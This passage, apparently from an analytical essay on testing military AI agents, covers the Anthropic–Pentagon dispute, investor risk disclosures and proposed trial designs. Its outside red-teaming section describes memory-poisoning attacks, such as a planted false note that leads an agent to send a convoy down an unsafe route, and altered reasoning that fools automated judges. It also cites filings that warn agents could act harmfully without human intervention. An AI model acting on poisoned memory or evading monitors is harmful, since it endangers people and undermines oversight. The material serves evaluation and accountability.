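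Amodei says he offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the models more reliable, but the Pentagon did not accept. Instead, it insisted on contracts that allow "any lawful use". On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic repeated in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that using current models in fully autonomous weapons would endanger American troops and civilians.

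The government's public replies have been more about control than reliability. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* reports that in March the government's lawyers called Anthropic an "unacceptable risk to national security". Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that in November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told CNBC that the company's terms of service were the problem. He said they ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which are much broader restrictions than the two Amodei described. Michael did not argue that Claude was reliable enough to choose targets by itself.

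The courts split over the designation, which the Pentagon had made under two laws. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that in August a California court struck down the designation under one law as retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The appeals court gave weight to Anthropic's theoretical ability to alter its models through updates, and to past cases of a model refusing government requests, although Anthropic had since resolved them. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October and that 17 former US officials supported the request.

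The appeals court's reasoning points to another meaning of "reliable". A commander needs an agent that won't stop in the middle of an operation because its supplier objects to the task. An agent could be reliable in that sense and still often pick the wrong target, so Amodei and the Pentagon could both be right. Neither court ruling shows whether a language model can safely control a weapon.

An official told Axios in February that OpenAI, Google and xAI had all been more willing than Anthropic to work with the Pentagon, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic still won't give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its AI models* (2026). At the end of that month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement that he said preserved human responsibility for the use of force. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* reports that eight companies, including xAI and Google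 but not Anthropic, had been cleared for classified systems by 1 May. A company may permit all lawful uses of its model without claiming that the model is good at all of them, and leave that judgement to the customer.

Anthropic says that the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, so its admission that its product isn't good enough deserves more weight than a supplier's praise. But the company also benefits from a reputation for caution, and Harris and Cho report that public use of Claude surged during the dispute.

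In June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, and that several suppliers would give troops "true decision superiority", according to Fortune (2026). Using several suppliers protects the department if it loses one, but does not by itself improve decisions. Each switch also assigned an existing task to a new model, so earlier test results no longer fully applied. Staff could have gathered unusually good evidence by running the same tasks with both models and counting the errors. The Pentagon does not appear to have published any such comparison.

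### What companies tell their investors

Publicly traded companies must disclose risks that could hurt their investors, and these disclosures are much more cautious than sales material. In its annual report for 2025, Palantir warns that "AI algorithms and models may be flawed" and that third-party AI in its platforms could produce false or "hallucinatory" inferences. It also warns that it or its customers may find errors only after the software has shipped, and that its safeguards may not be sufficient.

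One of Palantir's warnings to investors closely matches the dispute over the school in Minab. It said that when something goes wrong, the source may be hard to find, and Palantir may be blamed for problems in another part of a customer's system. The company also warned that data errors could damage its business whether or not its platforms caused them. Its denial of responsibility for the outdated data in Maven is consistent with these warnings.

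Anthropic's filing for its stock market launch, submitted on 26 October 2026, devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). The company warns that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It also warns that agents could delete data or break into computers "before effective intervention is possible", according to NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning*. Anthropic acknowledges that it may not fully understand why its models behave as they do.

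These warnings are not test results. Jay Ritter, an expert on stock market launches, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose long lists of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Lawyers have good reason to include unlikely dangers, because investors can sue if a company fails to mention a serious risk. Palantir was warning investors about AI in its platforms in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The length of the list is also a poor measure of danger. SpaceX, which owns xAI, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to risks, but that doesn't show that its models are safer than Anthropic's.

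Sales material describes what a product could do when everything works, and the risk sections of company filings describe what could happen when it doesn't, but neither gives a failure rate. Buyers need to know how often the product would fail at the job they have in mind. The filings are still evidence against the claim that only outside critics doubt the reliability of these systems.

### The case for the industry

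Engineers run trials partly to find failures, so a supplier with a long list of failures may be testing well. Scale gives an example from 2020, when the Pentagon's Joint AI Center tested software that watched security cameras for intruders. The software did as well as human guards or better in bright daylight and full darkness, but much worse at dawn and dusk. The centre told bases they could halve the number of guards by day and night, but should keep a full guard at dawn and dusk and in bad weather.

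Knowing when the software failed made it more useful. If a base has ten guards on duty and dawn and dusk together last two hours a day, the instructions would save 110 of 240 guard-hours in good weather, or 46 percent. Scale doesn't report the detection rates, so an outsider can't check whether half the guards were enough. Still, a failed trial should lead to a clear statement like this of when to use the system and when to turn it off.

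Suppliers also argue that frequent updates make a product reliable, as Anduril did when it said its engineers were making progress on faults found in tests. Updates can improve reliability, but frequent ones leave less time to test each version. If a company releases a new version every week and each passes all 50 of its independent trials, the company can conclude only, by the rule of three, that each version fails less than 6 percent of the time. Results from earlier versions help if the changes were small. Scale describes feeding failures found in tests back into training, which is sensible as long as the developer then tests the agent on new cases.

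Andreessen's essay argues that agents should be compared with the real alternative, a tired officer with too many reports to read, rather than with perfection, as critics often do. The record of human error in war supports its premise. It would be wrong to reject an agent for sometimes failing if the staff it would help fail more often at the same task.

A fair comparison is between a staff with the agent and the same staff without it, and accounts for how much more the staff does with the agent. If a headquarters approves 100 strikes a month and 2 percent are wrongful, it makes two wrongful strikes. If an agent halves the error rate but lets the headquarters approve 300 strikes a month, three are wrongful. The higher pace might also shorten the war and save lives overall. Andreessen's prediction depends on all of these effects, so a lower error rate alone would not confirm it.

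Delay also carries risks. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, wrote in a 2023 statement for a Senate forum on AI that "we cannot pause our efforts" because adversaries would not pause theirs. But he also warned that without proper standards, the dangers of AI could outweigh its benefits. Scale adds that the United States is quickly running out of time to gain an advantage. However, it also describes many Chinese systems as immature and says that China struggles to make its technology reliable, which leaves somewhat more time for testing than Scale's warnings suggest.

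The harm caused by delay depends on the job. Scale says that writing a major war plan can take two years. A two-month test of a planning agent would add about 8 percent to one planning cycle, a delay worth accepting to find a serious fault. A unit under drone attack every night could lose many lives in two months without a working defence, so early use may be justified if the system's failures don't endanger friendly aircraft or civilians nearby.

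Suppliers may also have good evidence that they cannot publish. Palantir tells investors that its contracts and the sensitivity of its work limit what it can disclose, even in response to damaging news reports. This constraint is real, because an enemy could learn which type of jamming to use from published hit rates under different types.

Secrecy can explain why evidence is missing, but claims about a system still need evidence. Officials do publish favourable results, such as those from DASH 3, so a lack of published results may be weak evidence against a system. For example, if a system is equally likely to be good or bad, and officials publish 30 percent of good results and 5 percent of bad ones, then the chance that the system is good falls from 50 to about 42 percent when they publish nothing. Silence would be even weaker evidence for a highly classified programme, because officials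 publish almost nothing about it.

### Researchers' incentives

Researchers have an incentive to report failures, because a surprising failure in a famous model gets more attention than a finding that it works as expected. Evidence of a problem also helps them win funding to study it. For example, CSIS's article on the lack of military benchmarks also promoted CSIS's own benchmark project. Scale has interests on both sides because it sells agents and AI model testing.

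Some critics have also claimed more than their evidence supports, as Kane and Chaudhry did about hallucination and Claude's role in Iran. The claim that current tests cannot show how reliable agents are is broad, because it includes classified tests that outsiders have never seen. A safer claim is that the published tests do not show it.

The choice of tasks can bias results even when nobody is dishonest. Benchmark designers want tasks that separate good models from bad ones, so they tend to drop those that every model completes. Suppliers prefer to demonstrate tasks that their product does well. For example, an agent might always complete 70 of a staff's 100 regular tasks and succeed half the time on the other 30. A supplier who demonstrates the easy tasks would report 100 percent success, and a researcher who tests the hard ones would report 50 percent. The staff would see 85 percent if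 it did each task equally often.

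## Tests and records that could settle the disagreement

For a test to settle the disagreement, suppliers and critics would have to agree beforehand on the tasks, the measure and the pass mark. They would also need to test claims that evidence could disprove. "AI gives commanders decision advantage" is not such a claim, because its supporters could fit almost any result to it. The six propositions below are easier to disprove.

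| Proposition | Test and data | Result that favours suppliers | Result that favours sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staffs using the agent make fewer serious planning errors than staffs without it | Randomised uplift study with blind grading | Serious errors fall from 10 to 5 percent | Errors stay level or rise, even if plans come faster |
| The agent does as well on new scenarios as on its supplier's own | Secret scenarios from an outside team | Success falls by less than 5 points | Success falls by 15 points or more |
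| An enemy cannot easily mislead the agent | Outside attackers with a fixed amount of time | Attacks cause serious errors in under 1 percent of missions | Attacks do so in over 10 percent |
| Test results still hold after six months in service | The same test on the fielded agent and its frozen reference copy | Scores differ no more than repeated runs normally do | The fielded agent does clearly worse |
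| Officers catch most of the agent's serious errors | Planted errors in exercises at wartime pace | Officers reject at least 90 percent | Officers reject fewer than half |
| The agent causes no more harm in service than the process it replaced | Register of recommendations, decisions and outcomes | Harmful errors are no higher, per decision and in total | Either figure is higher |

The thresholds are only examples, and a result between them would leave the question open. An agent could pass some of these tests and fail others. If an agent cut planning errors but attackers could easily mislead it, a headquarters might use it on its own supply records but not on intercepted messages.

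### A randomised uplift study

CSIS wants armed forces to routinely compare work done with and without AI help. It likens these uplift studies to randomised trials in medicine, and suggests measuring time saved, errors avoided and reliability under uncertainty, with different measures for targeting, logistics and cyber defence.

Asking users whether an agent helps them is a poor substitute for measuring their performance. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced software developers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools have improved since then, but officers who praise a planning agent could be making the same mistake.

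A study with military staffs could run as follows:

1. The organisers define a serious error in writing, for example one that would probably lose a unit, break the law of war or make the mission fail.
2. Officers with no stake in the agent write the problems, including some with late or false data.
3. Ordinary staffs practise with the agent for several days, so that the study does not measure their first hour with new software.
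4. A random draw decides which problems each staff solves with the agent and which without it. The agent also solves every problem alone.
5. The clock runs until the staff would sign the plan, so checking time counts.
6. The organisers put all plans into one format, and two experienced commanders grade each plan without knowing its source.
7. The organisers report every measure they chose in advance, including the disappointing ones.

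Comparing the agent's solo plans with the versions officers finish shows whether officers improve its work or make it worse. The Air Force's DASH 3 experiment compared machines with people, but its published results include no scores for plans that officers finished from a machine's draft. One participant, Lt. Ashley Nguyen, told Henley that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions". The value of such a draft depends on whether officers find and fix the other 20 percent.

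Organisers have to trade realism against participation. Breaking Defense reports that DASH 3 used unclassified approximations of real performance data because certifying new software for classified networks can take months. The low classification also let Canadian and British officers take part. A force could run a large study this way, then repeat a small part of it on a classified network to see whether the benefit was similar.

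*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared future officers at West Point with civilians of similar age and education on a theoretical target-identification task, in which participants received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. It found some evidence that the cadets were better at judging when to rely on AI. A staff writing a plan together would be harder to test, but the experiment shows that the military can supply volunteers.

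Commands could also randomise the order in which units receive an agent during an ordinary roll-out. According to MeriTalk, Capt. Ryan Hetrick's GenAI Task Force, which built the cyber agent with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, relies on trained champions to spread its tools to other units. If 20 units wanted the agent and the champions could train ten at a time, a lottery could decide which ten went first. Three months later, the Army could compare the two groups' errors as well as the hours they worked.

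### How many cases a trial needs

Suppose staffs make a serious error in 10 percent of plans, and the agent cuts that to 5 percent. The organisers want 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement of that size. They also choose a 5 percent significance level, so that if the agent made no difference, only one study in 20 would wrongly report one. The standard formula for each group is

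n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) / (0.10 − 0.05)²

= 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025 ≈ 431.

The study therefore needs about 430 independent plans from staffs with the agent and 430 from staffs without it.

A typical exercise might yield 60 decisions, 30 in each group. The organisers would expect about three serious errors without the agent and one or two with it, a difference that luck could easily produce. They would have at most about a one-in-ten chance of detecting the improvement. If both groups made three errors, the agent's true effect could still be anywhere from lowering the error rate by roughly 15 percentage points to raising it by 15, so the result would not prove that the agent is safe or that it is useless.

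Fifteen such exercises would supply enough decisions if the decisions were all independent, but a tired or badly led staff tends to make several bad ones. If each exercise has a single staff that makes 30 decisions, either all with the agent or all without it, and those decisions have a modest correlation of 0.1, the study would need about 3.9 times as many decisions, which would take roughly 112 exercises. Having every staff work both ways avoids much of this increase, because a weak staff then lowers the scores both with and without the agent.

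Software can make a sample look much larger than it is by generating many solutions to the same problem. In DASH 2, two suppliers each generated 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems. If solutions to the same problem had a correlation of 0.3, each supplier's 6,000 would be equivalent to only about 66 independent cases.

Small exercises can still be useful in several ways:

- They can detect very large effects. If the gap in DASH 3 between 97 and 48 percent viable plans was real, about 15 independent plans per group would usually reveal it.
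- Two similar staffs can solve the same problem, one with the agent and one without. Suppose both fail on 4 percent of problems, only the unaided staff fails on 6 percent, and only the aided staff fails on 1 percent. About 220 problems would then be enough.
- Judges can give each plan a graded score. Detecting an improvement of half a standard deviation, a moderate gain, takes about 63 plans per group. But average scores can rise because routine work gets better while the rare disastrous plan remains as common as before.
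- Several commands or allies can use one protocol and pool their results.

The schedule is a bigger obstacle than the labor. If five officers spent an hour apiece on each of 860 plans, the study would take 4,300 working hours, or about two years of one person's time. Ten staffs that each solved three problems a day would finish in 29 days, which would leave one day for grading under the Pentagon's 30-day target for new models. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon missed a July date for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and has said nothing about their status. A standing trial would fit the schedule better. New versions would join as they appear, and each staff would be randomly assigned a version.

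### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, an agent receives live data and records its advice, but nobody acts on it. This exposes the agent to real weather and a real enemy without letting it cause direct harm.

The organisers first give the agent copies of the data feeds and block it from sending anything. A separate program timestamps and locks each recommendation so that nobody can improve it once the correct answer is known. Reviewers then examine every case where the agent and the staff disagreed, and a random sample of cases where they agreed. They see the two answers without knowing which came from the agent.

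In a hypothetical month, the warship agent and the human watch each classify 2,000 contacts and disagree on 100. Reviewers find the agent right on 60 of these, the watch on 30 and neither on 10. They also check 100 of the 1,900 cases where the two agreed and find two shared mistakes, which suggests about 38 across all 1,900. The agent therefore made about 78 errors, or 3.9 percent, and the watch about 108, or 5.4 percent. Without the sample of agreed cases, the reviewers would have missed about half of the agent's errors.

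This method suits questions of fact, such as whether a contact was a frigate. It is much weaker for plans, because nobody can know how the enemy would have responded to a plan the staff rejected. The shadow agent also can't ask another ship to turn its radar, so its map may be worse than it would be in real use. Because officers never see the advice, the method cannot test whether they would trust it too much. It is best used to decide whether to go ahead with a limited deployment.

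### Hostile testing by an outside team

Outside attackers should have access to the whole deployed system, including its memory, tools and operators. Richard and colleagues recommend attacking assembled groups of agents instead of single ones, but they report that no common protocol for this is public, even at the leading AI companies. A workable design might have five steps:

1. An office outside the programme hires the team and controls what it publishes.
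2. The team writes scenarios that the supplier has never seen, and retires each one after use.
3. It runs the scenarios without any attack, to measure how much the agent's success depends on familiar tests.
4. It attacks for a fixed number of hours and changes its methods as it learns.
5. After the supplier repairs the faults, the team tests again with new scenarios.

The run without attacks could settle the second proposition by itself. If an agent's true success rate is 95 percent on familiar scenarios and 80 percent on new ones, about 75 independent scenarios of each kind would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap.

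For the attacks, Richard and colleagues describe planting harmful entries in an agent's memory to see how they affect later plans. An attacker might store a false note in week one saying that a supply route is safe, then wait for the agent to send a convoy down it in week three. They also propose choosing which faults to plant from a published list of 14 ways in which groups of agents fail, in areas such as unclear instructions and poor checking of finished work.

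The team should judge what the agent did and ignore how well it explained itself. In one experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised automated judges' false-positive rates by up to 90 percent.

An outside team can prove that a system has a weakness by attacking it successfully. If the attacks fail, the system may still have weaknesses that the team did not find in the time it had, because no team can try everything an enemy might.

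### A register of recommendations and outcomes

Tests before fielding cannot show how much harm an agent does in a real campaign. To measure that harm, a force needs a register with a linked entry for every recommendation, including those officers ignored.

| Part of the entry | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | The advice, the agent's version and memory, and the date of each source |
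| Human decision | Whether the officer accepted, changed or rejected the advice, why, and how long it took |
| Action | What the force did, if anything |
| Outcome | What a reviewer outside the unit found: right, wrong or unresolved |

The register is useful because its parts are linked. After the strike on the school in Minab, investigators with such a register could have seen within minutes how old the site's classification was and whether anyone had questioned it. They could then have searched for other targets based on equally old data. Separate logs of strikes, software use and civilian deaths would make that search difficult.

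Investigators can learn even more if the system saves every model response, tool result and retrieved document. They can then replay a run with the saved responses, or change one document and see whether the recommendation changes. Richard and colleagues caution that a replay reproduces only the interactions that the recorder captured.

Nobody could verify every outcome at the current pace. Kane and Chaudhry report Project Maven's claim that it has accelerated targeting to 5,000 targets in a single day. At that pace, reviewers could check a random 1 percent, or 50 targets a day, and would have 1,500 cases after 30 days. If 15 were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 1 percent, give or take about half a percentage point. Reviewers should also investigate every report of harm, but keep those cases out of the estimate because they are not a random sample.

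Army Cyber Command's existing daily human checks could provide some of the evidence. The command could record each check in a register, including any errors that reviewers find later.

US law supports part of this for the intelligence agencies. *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (Toh, 2025) explains that section 6602 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires them to track and evaluate how well their AI performs. Toh warns that this could become a formality unless agencies turn words like "efficacy" into specific measures. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, would go further for the Pentagon. It would require realistic tests, logs, record retention and continuous monitoring for uses such as lethal targeting, and an official at or above the level of under secretary would have to approve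 each use in writing. But the bill's minimum requirements set no error rate that an agent must beat, and keeping logs that investigators can search does not verify outcomes.

### What civilian reporting systems offer

Since 2021, the US road safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. It publishes the reports but warns that they do not include the miles driven, so a company with more crashes may simply have more cars. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, also publishes its mileage, so outsiders can calculate its crash rate and compare it with human drivers'. The duty to report also needs enforcement. In 2024, Waymo's rival Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty after its reports omitted that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian.

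Aviation relies more on protecting the people who report. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which pilots, controllers and mechanics use to describe mistakes and near misses. NASA removes names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations if the person reports within ten days. These protections do not cover crimes or accidents. The system reveals dangers that have not yet caused a crash, but because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports does not measure how common a danger is.

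Armed forces already combine these two approaches for aircraft. The US Air Force publishes the rate of serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours for each type of aircraft, and it keeps confidential safety investigations separate from the ones that assign blame. For agents, armed forces could similarly publish the rate of serious errors per 10,000 recommendations and give similar protection to operators who admit to approving a bad recommendation.

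A bill before Congress, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would create a Pentagon-wide programme for reporting AI incidents. The programme would cover harm, operation outside approved limits, serious loss of reliability, and events that could foreseeably have caused serious harm. For the most serious problems, the Pentagon would have to confirm that repairs were in place before anyone used the system again. Congress would receive an unclassified report each year from 2027 to 2031, with an optional classified annex.

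The annual report would have to state how many incidents occurred, but not how many times the systems were used. Suppose one command reports 12 incidents in 60,000 recommendations and another reports three in 1,000. The first looks four times worse by incident count, although its incident rate is one-fifteenth of the second's. Adding a column for the number of uses would let readers compare the rates.

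The protection for people who report may also be too narrow. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that the draft bars retaliation only "on the basis of that report alone". The firm also calls the definitions "incredibly broad" and suggests that contractors might hesitate to share unfinished models. Wiley Rein advises contractors, so it stresses their burdens, but a supplier that hides early versions would defeat the programme's purpose. The House passed its bill, including the programme, on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In mid-November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the final act's future uncertain.

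Medical regulation is more helpful on updates. A change plan approved by the US Food and Drug Administration describes the changes a manufacturer intends to make, the tests and pass marks for each, and the risks. A military supplier could similarly commit to replacing a model only if the new one makes as few serious errors as the old one, or fewer, on a secret set of scenarios. The pass mark would then be settled before the 30-day clock starts and before anyone knows which result would be convenient.

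### Evidence under secrecy

Publishing detailed results, such as hit rates under each type of jamming, can help an enemy, and even a monthly average can reveal too much. If an enemy introduced a new decoy in March and the published error rate jumped that month, they would learn that the decoy worked.

Yearly totals reveal much less. A force could publish the number of recommendations, the share that reviewers checked and the number of serious errors, without naming places, sensors or targets. It could also delay publication, for example until a year after it retires that version of the agent. The delay gives incomplete protection, because a newer version may share the old one's weakness. It also means that the public learns of a fault too late to influence the agent's use.

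Auditors with security clearances could see the details in the meantime. The Government Accountability Office's October survey shows that an outside body can examine military AI projects and publish unclassified findings. For tests of agents, auditors would need the full register, the right to choose their own sample, and a list of every trial the department had started. They could then publish how many trials finished and how many met their pass marks, which would stop officials from releasing only the successes. The public would still have to trust the auditors, so they should answer to Congress or another body outside the programme.

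Even without secrecy, some facts would be missing, because the force itself often does not know what happened. A building may be out of investigators' reach in enemy territory, or a dead man's role may remain in dispute. Leaving such cases out can make an agent look more reliable than it is. Suppose reviewers verify 700 of 1,000 strikes and find 14 wrong, which is 2 percent. The true rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 1.4 percent, if none of the 300 unresolved strikes were wrong, to 31.4 percent, if all of them were. If investigators chose 60 of the unresolved strikes at random, settled them all and found six wrong, the best estimate for the whole campaign would rise to 4.4 percent. Some cases can't be settled by any investigator, and an honest register would report them as unresolved.
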